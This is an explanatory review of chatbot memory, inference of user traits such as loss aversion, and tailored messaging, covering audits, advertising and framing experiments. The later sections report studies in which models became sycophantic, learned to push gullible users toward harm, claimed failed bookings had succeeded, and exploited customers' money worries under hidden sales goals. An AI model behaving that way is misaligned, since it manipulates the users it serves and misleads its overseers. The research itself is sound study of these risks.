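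The study also found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier memories. It reports this as the share of memories grounded in what users said, but the figure measures word overlap, and in a long history many words will match by chance. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

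Their second test is a better guide. GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. Some entries got low ratings because the information came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

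About 7% of the memory entries contained data that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health, and ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of participants. According to its documentation at the time, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details unless the user asked. The labels are approximate because GPT-4o assigned them, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on this task.

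Zaman and Hoque also argue that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into permanent characteristics, for example by noting that the user has a persistent dry cough. Their examples are convincing, but their totals don't support their other claim, that memory favours the riskiest material. They rated about 3.6% of the memories as high risk, the same share as in the conversations. Symptoms made up only 4% of the health disclosures in memory, compared with 16% in conversations.

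### The system that replaced it

Both audits describe a system that is no longer ChatGPT's default. OpenAI introduced a new one in June 2026, described in *Dreaming*. The old system wrote notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue, and the notes became outdated. The new one works in the background and uses many conversations to continually rewrite a broader account of the user. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

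According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's own tests found that factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. The rate of following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%.

The change could make trait estimates more or less accurate. A system that compares many conversations can more easily notice that Marta was panicking only in exam week, but it could also combine a dozen weak hints into one confident description. OpenAI's tests cover facts, preferences and the passage of time, so they don't show which happens.

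The new system is also harder to study, and another team could not easily repeat either audit on it. Users now see a summary by default instead of a list of entries, though they can switch back to the list. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the data users can download no longer includes memories.

### Are the notes right, and do they help?

A chatbot's note about a user can accurately reflect a conversation and still be wrong about the person. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested each step of personalization on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and on the artificial conversations that developers often use instead.

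Llama 3.3 70B listed lasting facts and preferences for each user, and paid annotators marked each item as accepted, rejected or uncertain. The share of problematic items was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for artificial ones. Among the uncertain items, the most common fault (54%) was overgeneralisation, such as concluding that someone "is learning French" from a single request for a translation. Another 16% mistook details of the task for facts about the user. In one case, the model recorded that a user had five years of marketing experience, a detail from a fictional cover letter.

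The next step was to decide which notes should affect the answer to a new question, and LLMs picked 20% to 40% more notes than people did. The models agreed strongly with one another, so a developer who used one model to check another would have missed the problem. In the last step, people judged the personalised reply no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges widely preferred the personalised one.

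These judgments also have limits. The annotators were reading strangers' chats, and they agreed with each other only modestly (0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Unlike them, Marta would know whether she is learning French. She might also not want a note used even if it is accurate.

Some of the errors are easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues used the annotators' decisions to train a small model to flag doubtful notes. It caught 93% of the problematic ones, although about four in ten of its warnings were false alarms. In a test with 250 notes, sending flagged notes back for revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%. A company that stored trait estimates could add the same check, but would have to train the model on questionnaire scores or repeated choices instead of annotators' opinions.

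### Profiles can make a chatbot more agreeable

Knowing more about a user may also make a model more likely to tell them what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students replace their usual chatbot with one running on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent it an average of 90 queries each.

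The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, giving them either no background, an artificial conversation, a student's real conversations, or a short memory profile based on those real conversations. A separate LLM checked whether each reply acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking. The method comes from an earlier study of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In that study, models approved of the person's behaviour in 42% of the cases where the forum had condemned it.

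Jain and colleagues report that memory profiles had the largest effect on sycophancy in three of the models, increasing it by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, compared with no background. Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy didn't change significantly with a profile but rose by 25% with the full conversations. GPT 5.1's didn't change significantly with either.

Artificial conversations alone raised sycophancy by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the effect does not depend on the user. Any long, friendly exchange may make some models more agreeable.

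In a second experiment, two models explained political topics with and without access to a student's conversations, and the students rated how far each explanation reflected their own views. The explanations leaned towards a student's views only when the model could infer them. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. In those cases, the ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale than when the model inferred them incorrectly.

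The sample was small and young, and the result for GPT 5.1 shows that the problem isn't inevitable. Still, the study is a warning for anyone testing trait-based tailoring. If an app adds Marta's profile to the model instruction and she likes the new replies better, the model may have used her loss aversion well, or it may simply have become more flattering. Giving some users a stranger's profile would help to distinguish these explanations, because the replies should be about as flattering but fit the user much worse.

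### The picture that no file shows

Deleting every note about Marta wouldn't stop the model from inferring things about her from the conversation. As an LLM processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which can carry information about who is probably writing. The software doesn't need to save these to a profile, because the model recomputes them whenever it processes the text.

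In 2024, a Harvard team led by Yida Chen built a dashboard that displayed a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the chat. The team trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read these estimates from the activations of an open model. Users could change the estimates and watch the replies change. The dashboard didn't cover personality traits, and the method requires access to a model's internals, which companies don't normally give to users of their commercial chatbots.

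Researchers can more easily test what a model concludes about users when asked. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users described themselves. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket. Its weighted F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a history contained most of the evidence for country and gender.

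The country score is less surprising given that the language of a chat history can suggest where the user lives, as Portuguese suggests Brazil. The model misidentified half of the women as men, mainly because it associated technical questions with men, and it didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. An assistant that adjusted its tone to such guesses would be tailoring its replies to a stereotype. If it mistook a woman who writes software for a man, she would find no stored note to correct.

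The experiment shows that much can still be inferred from a record after the stated facts are removed, but not that a chatbot makes these guesses, or acts on them, when someone asks it for a recipe.

### What the companies say, and how advertising uses memory

In its help pages on memory and advertising and its announcement of the new memory system, OpenAI does not say that it estimates users' personality, reward sensitivity or loss aversion. To avoid showing advertisements to minors, it does estimate users' age from signals that include when they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

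In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States for people on the free plan and the lower-priced Go plan. The advertisements are labeled and appear below the reply. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by October the advertisements were available in 89 countries and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

The advertisement a user sees always depends on the current conversation. If the user has personalised ads switched on, it can also depend on past chats, memories and which advertisements the user has clicked or hidden. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* tells marketers that this lets the system reflect people's "broader interests and preferences". OpenAI didn't initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

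*OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes how OpenAI's system matches advertisements to conversations. One part of the system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for advertisements that fit, while a language model uses the chat to select candidates. Advertisers can't see the queries, and OpenAI has no plans to give them reports on individual prompts (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*). This protects users' conversations, but it also prevents advertisers from checking what the system inferred a user wanted.

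OpenAI states that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never receive chats or memories. But when personalised ads are on, the system can use the current chat, "including personalized model responses", to choose ads, so a memory may shape a reply that then affects which ads the user sees.

A system like this could also exploit a trait without estimating it. It selects advertisements partly for their "expected relevance and outcomes" and can use a user's responses to earlier ones. If Marta keeps clicking on offers that are about to expire, it might learn to show her more of them without calculating λ. There is no public evidence that ChatGPT's system does this, and a company's statement that it doesn't estimate loss aversion wouldn't rule it out.

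Information about the other large companies is mostly second-hand. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history and that Meta's AI app tailors replies using activity on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers disagree about Anthropic's Claude. Dash and colleagues group it with chatbots that retain information from past conversations, while Zaman and Hoque say it relies mainly on material that users manage themselves, such as project files. Dash and colleagues' account seems better supported because it cites Anthropic's announcement of a memory feature, while Zaman and Hoque cite a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This evidence doesn't show whether Google, Meta or Anthropic estimates users' personality or motivational traits.

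### Viewing, correcting and deleting

ChatGPT users can read their memory summary, correct it, or ask the chatbot what it remembers. A "Sources" list under some replies shows which chats, files or memories contributed. OpenAI states that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and that the source list may not show every factor behind a reply. ChatGPT may therefore still have a note that Marta hates losing progress, even if it isn't in her summary.

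To remove her remark about the streak from ChatGPT, Marta has to delete the saved memory and the chat it came from, then check the summary, her archived chats, her files and any connected apps. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. "Don't mention this again" is quicker, but it only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up and doesn't delete the source. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats either, so ChatGPT may pick up the same details from them if she turns memory back on.

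The closest published measure of how well these controls work is the 71.3% score for following preferences. OpenAI counts instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again" as preferences, alongside being vegetarian or living near San Francisco. The score doesn't separately measure how often ChatGPT obeys that kind of instruction, but it suggests that users shouldn't rely on ChatGPT to do so.

The move from a list to a summary has also made memory less precise for some users. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user asks for a way to pin exact memories so that the system can't rewrite or merge them.

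Users can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized" before they start. The chat then does not use existing memories or create new ones, unless the user later saves it.

### Rewriting a question before sending it

Dash and colleagues propose acting before the chatbot receives the message. They first trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory, using about 87 examples from five users. Human raters found the imitations very similar to the real memories in roughly 80% of cases, so anyone who holds a person's chats could probably build a comparable profile. They then trained the same models to reword questions, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The tool, called Attribution Shield, is meant to warn users about what a chatbot might infer and suggest a safer wording.

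The main result, that over 94% of the rewritten questions prevent attribution, comes from about 36 questions. GPT-4o compared each original question with its rewritten version and chose the one that tied the content less closely to the user. It chose the rewritten version 94.4% of the time for one method and 100% for the other. Two of the researchers made similar judgments and also found that the replies stayed as useful in 87% to 91% of cases.

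The researchers tested only the wording of the rewritten questions, not whether ChatGPT would still save a memory from them. One of their own examples suggests it might. A user asked what the philosopher Schopenhauer meant by a sentence about the subject that knows all things. The question contained nothing personal, but ChatGPT noted that the user was exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject, and it could just as easily note that someone is exploring ways to quit cannabis.

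## How a system chooses and words a message

Once Marta's app has estimated how likely she is to be loss averse, it has to choose between "Don't lose your streak" and "Earn your badge". The right choice depends on that estimate and on how much each wording helps or harms users who are loss averse and users who aren't.

### How sure does the app need to be?

Suppose that a loss frame, compared with a gain frame, raises the response rate by 4 percentage points among loss-averse users and lowers it by 3 points among everyone else. (These numbers are invented.) If p is the probability that Marta is loss averse, the expected change from sending her the loss frame is

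4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3

This is positive when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. The app should therefore send her the loss frame even if the chance that she is loss averse is slightly under 50%, because the gain from a correct guess is larger than the loss from a wrong one.

In general, the threshold is the harm of a wrong guess divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a correct one. The same reasoning applies in medicine. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

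*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* points out that patients and doctors can have different thresholds. Companies and their users can too. The company may count only responses, while Marta also dislikes being nagged. If her annoyance raises the harm of wrongly using a loss frame from 3 to 6, her threshold rises to 6/10.

A poor estimate can cancel the gain from tailoring. Suppose half of an app's users are loss averse, roughly the share that Chapman and colleagues found among Americans. Suppose also that the app labels half of its users "loss averse" and sends loss frames only to them. The table compares the results with those of sending everyone a gain frame.

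| Approach | Average change in response rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Loss frame for everyone | +0.50 |
| Tailoring, labels always correct | +2.00 |
| Tailoring, labels 63% correct | +0.71 |
| Tailoring, labels 57% correct | +0.50 |
| Tailoring, labels 53% correct | +0.36 |

When estimates correlate at 0.4 with the trait, about 63% of labels are correct, and tailoring adds only 0.2 points over sending everyone the loss frame. When 57% are correct, tailoring adds nothing. A questionnaire and a lottery task agree about a person's attitude to risk only about 53% of the time. If labels were that accurate, the app would do better to ignore them, because a user labelled "not loss averse" would still have a 47% chance of being loss averse, which is above the threshold of 3/7.

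An app that stores a probability for each user instead of a label can avoid this mistake by switching to the gain frame only when the probability falls below 3/7. With a weak estimate, few users will have a probability that low. The app also needs the effects of each frame, here 4 and −3, and designs differ in where they get them.

### Rules, bandits and language models

The simplest design is a fixed rule that maps a trait to a frame, such as "send loss frames to prevention-focused users". Anyone can read the rule and check whether the app follows it. But the rule is based on a theory of what works, and if that theory is wrong, the app will keep sending the wrong frame.

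A contextual bandit is an algorithm that picks one of a few options in each situation and learns from the results which works best. It could learn that loss-averse users prefer badges after all. It needs many responses and a measure of success that reflects what the designer wants.

The third design puts the user's profile in the model instruction and lets an LLM choose the frame and write the message. The LLM can mention the sore knee that Marta complained about this morning, which neither a rule nor a bandit with ready-made messages can do. However, its choice of frame depends on its training and on the wording of the instruction. Unless the developer adds feedback, the LLM cannot learn whether its last message worked.

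### Thompson sampling, step by step

A bandit algorithm has to balance using the message that has worked best so far against testing the others. Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, does this with random draws. Suppose Marta has opened two of the ten gain-framed messages the app sent her and four of the ten loss-framed ones.

1. For each frame, the app calculates how plausible every possible open rate is, given her record. If it started by treating all rates as equally likely, its averages are now 25% for gain frames and 42% for loss frames, with wide ranges around both.
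2. It draws one rate at random from each range. More plausible rates are more likely to come up.
3. It sends the frame with the higher draw.
4. It records whether Marta opens the message.
5. It updates the range for that frame and repeats the process the next day.

With this record, the loss frame has the higher draw 82% of the time, so the app still sends a gain frame on about one day in six. With ten times as many messages and the same open rates, the gain frame would have the higher draw only about once in 1,000 days. The app experiments less as evidence builds up, but a few unlucky days at the start don't make it stop trying badges. Once one frame almost always has the higher draw, though, the app will be slow to detect a change in Marta.

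The contextual version replaces the two open rates with an equation that predicts the response from facts about the user and the message. The app draws a set of coefficients for the equation, predicts the response to each message and sends the message with the highest prediction. To tailor messages to a trait, the equation needs an *interaction*, a term that lets the effect of a loss frame depend on the trait. Without one, the equation ranks the messages in the same order for every user.

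### A 30-day trial with a bandit and an LLM

*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs in a 30-day exercise trial. Ninety-three people enrolled, and 54 took an active part. A companion paper, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026), reports that most were young adults at a university and that the average age was about 22.

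Every day for four weeks, the app asked participants about their mood, their stress, their confidence about exercising, how likely they were to exercise with others, and their regulatory focus (whether they were leaning towards pursuing gains or avoiding losses). Participants also wrote a short note about their day. The app then picked one of five delivery methods at random and sent a message of one of four types: a gain frame, a loss frame, a prompt to track their own activity, or a comparison with other people. Participants rated the message's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

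| Delivery method | Choice of message type | Wording | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | Template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Thompson sampling | Template | 2.76 |
| LLM | LLM | LLM | 3.79 |
| LLM with history | LLM, given recent messages and ratings | LLM | 3.89 |
| Bandit and LLM | Thompson sampling | LLM | 3.79 |

People rated the LLM's messages about a point higher than the templates. Adding a bandit made no detectable difference to ratings of the LLM's messages, and the bandit did little better than chance with templates. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their templates were short, so people may have preferred the LLM's messages because they were longer.

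The templates also did not use the daily notes. In interviews, participants said they expected a reply that matched what they had put in. One said, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." Another had shared news of a relative's death and received a generic reply. The LLM's advantage therefore seems to come largely from responding to what people wrote that day, which doesn't require a trait estimate.

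The bandit's poor results are weak evidence about whether a bandit can match frames to people. The equation that Song and colleagues give for it has a coefficient for each daily measure and one for each message type, but no interactions between them. A change in someone's regulatory focus therefore raises or lowers the predictions for all four message types by the same amount, so it can't change which one is highest. Each of the two methods with a bandit also used a single bandit for all participants, so it could learn only which type of message people liked best on average.

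### Which messages people preferred

Gain frames had the highest average rating (3.74), followed by self-monitoring prompts (3.22), comparisons with others (3.13) and loss frames (2.93). Part of the 0.81 gap between gain and loss frames arose because the LLM's wording was more popular and a larger share of the gain frames had it. When the LLM chose the type, it picked gain frames 60% to 70% of the time. The gap was 0.53 after the researchers adjusted for the delivery method and other factors.

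The two templates differed in content as well as frame. The benefits in the gain template were more energy and a better mood that evening, while the harms in the loss template were weight gain, poor sleep and heart problems. A low rating for that health warning therefore doesn't show how people would rate a loss-framed message about something else, such as "Don't lose your streak".

Under regulatory fit theory, people should rate gain frames higher relative to loss frames the more promotion-focused they are. The estimates moved in that direction, but by only 0.07 rating points for each point on the seven-point focus scale. The interactions between regulatory focus and message type were not statistically significant, but they were also imprecise. The 95% interval for gain frames compared with self-monitoring prompts runs from about −0.12 to 0.43, so the trial could have missed a useful matching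 effect.

The study also tested matching to a state rather than a trait. The app asked about regulatory focus every day, and the analysis used each day's answer, which could change from one day to the next. An average of each person's answers over the month would be closer to a trait.

The LLM's instruction also partly constrained its choice of frame. It linked prevention focus to loss framing and promotion focus to gain framing, so the design included a version of the fixed rule. The LLM may have chosen so many gain frames because participants mostly leaned towards promotion, or because it tends to produce positive messages.

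An LLM that seldom sends loss frames produces little evidence about who responds to them. The bandits spread their choices more evenly across the four types. Some participants enjoyed the variety, and one said that people choosing for themselves might stick to a single approach.

The trial found little evidence of a lasting change in motivation. The researchers could match surveys from before and after the trial for only 28 people. These people reported less guilt about not exercising, but they also agreed more strongly that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The final survey also took place during exams, and one participant wrote that exercise was "too precious to even think about right now".

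The bandits learned from ratings, not step counts. If loss frames irritated people but got them to walk more, the bandits would have learned to avoid them even though they worked. The ratings may also depend on what people know about the system. In the interviews, nine participants ranked ten of their messages, learned how the system had produced each one, and ranked them again. In the second ranking, messages from the LLM alone fell and the bandit's templates rose.

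### Single messages or repeated exposure?

Tailoring might work even if no single message is noticeably better, because a consistent style could build rapport over time. Hofer and colleagues suggest this explanation for the results of their 90-person study, *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*. Personality-informed messages were no better individually, but people who saw a larger share of them gave higher ratings overall.

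The study draws on communication accommodation theory, which holds that people build rapport by adapting to each other's way of speaking. The researchers adopted the theory only after seeing the results, so the study doesn't test it.

This explanation is hard to accept because it attributes a difference in ratings to about four extra messages that had no detectable advantage of their own. Participants rated an average of 26 messages each, all in one session, and the share of personality-informed messages ranged only from 40% to 57%. Yet the quarter of people with the highest shares gave ratings about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than the quarter with the lowest.

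More likely, some participants rated more generously than others. For nearly all the outcomes, differences between people accounted for more than half of the variation in ratings. The association appeared in 14 of 17 outcomes, but these results are not independent, because a generous rater will tend to score a message highly on several outcomes.

To test the idea of rapport, researchers could randomly assign people to receive only personality-informed messages, none, or a mixture for several weeks. They could probably start with a simple instruction to the model, since fine-tuning it or giving it examples of other people's feedback produced no consistent improvement in this study.

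### Exploiting a trait without naming it

A chatbot trained on users' approval can exploit a trait that nobody has estimated, just as an advertising system that learns from clicks can. If agreeable people apologise more often and are slightly more likely to give a pushy reply a thumbs-up, training on those ratings will make pushy replies more common after an apology.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to produce replies that earned a thumbs-up. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, described in the background text as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in.

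Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to do this because the background text let it tell the groups apart, and each group rewarded a different reply. The model also learned to target users when details other than the word "gullible" distinguished them.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Using another LLM to remove bad examples from the training data helped only in some settings. In a booking task, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

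A real chatbot may not have such clear cues. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model can't see what a user wants. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to comfort simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Other Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

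The model became more approving of everyone as the share of validation seekers in training rose. For every 10 percentage points added to that share, it cleared at-fault posters of blame 3 to 4 points more often. Asking for honesty barely helped. Approval of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 points when they made no request.

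When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the model mostly targeted validation seekers, as in the earlier experiment. It cleared them of blame at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other posters who were at fault.

The difference probably depends on how well a model can tell users apart. When the goals were hidden, a user's opening message predicted the goal with only 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A stored profile could supply the missing information. Williams and colleagues raise a similar possibility about chatbot memory, but neither team tested it. Both experiments used simulated users and mostly small models.

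A similar problem is well documented in one deployed product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which probably made the model more agreeable. Small user trials had looked good because participants liked the new version. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The case shows that training on approval can go wrong at scale, but it does not show that ChatGPT learned to target particular kinds of people.

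An LLM with a sales goal can also exploit a weakness that the user mentions, without further training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer assistants for invented companies. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended when it had no goal, then told it to promote the other one. In one example, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

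To check whether the models targeted vulnerable customers, the researchers paired each customer message with one that said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Among the nine open models, the sales goal raised the use of the customer's situation as a selling point by 10.4 percentage points more when money was tight than when it wasn't. The difference between customers who said they were anxious and those who said they were calm was 6.7 points. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money worries in this way, although the basic instruction told them only to get the customer to choose the option.

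Results varied widely among newer models. The two effects were 21.6 and 19.4 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash, while GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no significant targeting of vulnerable customers. In one case, GPT-5.4 mini advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. The study measured what the assistants wrote, so it doesn't show how many customers would have followed the advice.

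Being short of money is a circumstance, not a trait, but a stored note that Marta hates losing progress would reach the model in much the same way. An outsider could detect some of this behaviour. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier that read the customer's message and the reply, and it distinguished exploitative selling from ordinary selling 83% of the time. It was much harder to tell whether the company had set a sales goal. When commercial models were told to hide the goal, a classifier trained only on openly stated goals did little better than chance.

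## Do messages matched to loss aversion or reward sensitivity work?

The worked example in the previous section assumed that a loss frame helps by 4 points with loss-averse users and hurts by 3 with everyone else. Bauer, Grunewald and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Targeting by Scaled Behavioral Measurement*, report similar figures from a real online shop. They measured loss aversion in a few hundred people, predicted it for everyone else and recorded what people bought, which is close to a full test of what Marta's app is meant to do.

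### A discount to secure or to lose

In autumn 2020, a German fashion retailer showed each visitor to its website one of two banners. The gain-framed banner read "Secure your discount of up to 70% on items on sale", and the loss-framed banner replaced "Secure" with "Don't lose". Software picked the banner at random when a visitor first arrived and used cookies to keep showing the same one. It recorded 242,228 visits with the gain-framed banner and 242,108 with the loss-framed one.

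A pop-up invited some of these visitors to a survey, and 582 took part. Each received a 15% voucher and could either keep it or swap it for a coin toss between a 5% voucher and a better one. The better voucher was worth 20%, 25% or 30%, and software chose which at random. If a voucher's value is proportional to its percentage, each gamble corresponds to a different cutoff for λ:

| Better voucher | Possible gain and loss (percentage points) | People refuse if their λ is above |
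|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 and 10 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 10 and 10 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 15 and 10 | 1.5 |

Bauer and colleagues sorted people into six categories by which gamble they saw and whether they took it. They put those who refused in the top three categories and called them loss averse (43.1% of the sample). This label is loose, because someone with a λ of 0.8 would refuse the first gamble and count as loss averse despite giving losses less weight than gains. Someone who would refuse all three gambles could end up in any of the top three categories, depending on which one the software offered. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is coarse and argue that a better one would make targeting more effective.

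Among these 582 people, the loss frame raised spending by about 28% of the average for those who had refused their gamble and lowered it by about 38% for those who had accepted. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but rewording a banner is unlikely to have such large effects, and in a sample this small, a few big orders can change the averages substantially. The pop-up appeared after the software had assigned the banner, so the wording could also have influenced who joined the survey or what they chose.

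The researchers then used the two-step method described earlier. They trained a classifier on data from the 582 people to predict a visitor's category from 33 features available to any website, such as device, browser, region, internet provider and the page where the visitor entered the shop. They applied the classifier to about 481,000 other visits.

| Visits | Share of visits | Effect of the loss frame on revenue | p-value |
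|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +0.06% | 0.96 |
| Predicted loss averse | 43.1% | +3.98% | just under 0.08 |
| Everyone else | 56.9% | −2.89% | 0.105 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the frame made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. (The paper's text gives the overall effect as +0.63%, but its regression gives 0.06%, which also fits the two group results. The larger figure is probably a misplaced decimal point.)

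The 6.9-point difference between the groups is statistically significant (p < 0.02), although neither group's result is significant by itself. This difference is the experiment's best evidence that the loss frame affected the two groups differently.

### How certain is the gain from targeting?

If the shop shows the loss frame only to visitors whom the model predicts to be loss averse, everyone else still sees the usual banner, and revenue from them stays the same. The overall gain is therefore 0.431 × 3.98%, or about 1.7%. This is close to the statistically significant gain of 1.6% that Bauer and colleagues report (95% interval 1.4% to 1.8%).

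That interval is much too narrow. The researchers drew 100 random halves of their data, estimated the gain in each half, and calculated the interval for the average of the 100 estimates. But all the halves came from the same set of visits. Drawing 10,000 halves would make the interval about ten times narrower without adding any information about how other shoppers behave.

A more realistic interval accounts for the uncertainty in the 3.98% figure, whose p-value implies a standard error of about 2.3 points. Multiplying that by 0.431 gives a standard error of about 1 point for the overall gain, and a 95% interval from roughly −0.2% to +3.6%. Targeting probably increased revenue, but the data are also compatible with no gain.

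The same problem affects a comparison with causal forests. A causal forest is an algorithm that learns directly from an experiment which kinds of people respond to a treatment, without any theory of why. Using the same 33 features and the same test data, it produced an estimated gain of 0.16%, against 1.94% for the loss-aversion model. Bauer and colleagues suggest that loss aversion is easier to learn because researchers can observe each person's choice about the voucher, but nobody can observe how a visitor would have reacted to the other banner. This is reasonable, but the intervals again come from repeatedly splitting one dataset. The real uncertainty is probably about two percentage points either way for each method, so a gap of 1.8 points doesn't show that one is better.

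### Loss aversion or the visitor's device?

Even if the gain is real, loss aversion may not be the reason for it. Bauer and colleagues report that the predicted categories have nearly the same distribution as the measured ones, but this would also be true of a model that assigned categories at random in the right proportions. A better test is whether the model correctly predicts the choices of people left out of its training. The researchers used this kind of test to tune the model but don't report its accuracy, even in the appendix.

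Visitors whom the model labelled loss averse also spent about 15% more than the others when they saw the ordinary banner. In the survey sample, people who refused their gamble spent only about 5% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model may therefore have partly identified people who had more money or had already decided to buy.

The appendix suggests that the effect of the loss frame may have depended on visitors' devices rather than their loss aversion. In the survey, people on phones and tablets were less loss averse, so device type could help the model predict loss aversion. Mobile visitors also spent far less. The loss frame changed revenue by about +5.7% on computers and −1.6% on mobile devices. That gap of 7.3 percentage points is about as large as the gap between visitors with high and low predicted loss aversion.

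Computers accounted for about 24% of visits. If the shop had shown the loss frame on computers and the gain frame on everything else, the estimated improvement would have been about 1.3% (0.238 × 5.66%). A simple device rule would have achieved most of the 1.7% without a survey or a theory of loss aversion. This estimate is also weak, because the device gap narrowly misses the usual significance threshold and device was one of four characteristics the researchers checked. They could test whether device explains the improvement by comparing visitors with high and low predicted loss aversion who used the same type of device.

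More evidence may already exist. The trial's public registration, *The relationship between individual loss-aversion and the effectiveness of discount framing* (Bauer, 2020), describes five groups of visitors who saw different intensities of loss framing, but the 2026 paper covers only two. If the model predicts loss aversion, it should also predict who responded to the other versions. The registration also lists returned goods among the main outcomes, but the paper gives no results for them. Returns matter in fashion because someone who buys a coat to avoid losing a discount may send it back.

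### Flossing and the BIS/BAS scales

Psychologists had tried matching message frames to people's motivation long before this. In *Dispositional Motivations and Message Framing* (2004), Mann, Sherman and Updegraff gave students the BIS/BAS questionnaire and then one of two articles about dental floss. The gain-framed article was titled "Great Breath, Healthy Gums Only a Floss Away", and the loss-framed one "Floss Now and Avoid Bad Breath and Gum Disease". Each student took home seven pieces of floss, and a week later 63 students reported how many they had used.

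Neither article worked better overall. Students with high BIS scores relative to their BAS scores reported more flossing after the loss-framed article, and students with the opposite pattern reported more after the gain-framed one. This is the matching effect that Marta's app depends on. But the p-value was about 0.04 in an analysis of 59 students, and nobody verified their reports of flossing.

The study also provides little evidence about reward sensitivity in particular. Mann and colleagues combined all the BAS items and subtracted the result from the BIS score, so each student had a single number for both systems. The effect might come entirely from differences in sensitivity to punishment.

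In an earlier experiment on eating breakfast that Mann and colleagues cite, however, prevention-focused people were more persuaded by messages that didn't match their focus. The researchers who ran it thought the matched messages might have upset these people and led them to argue back.

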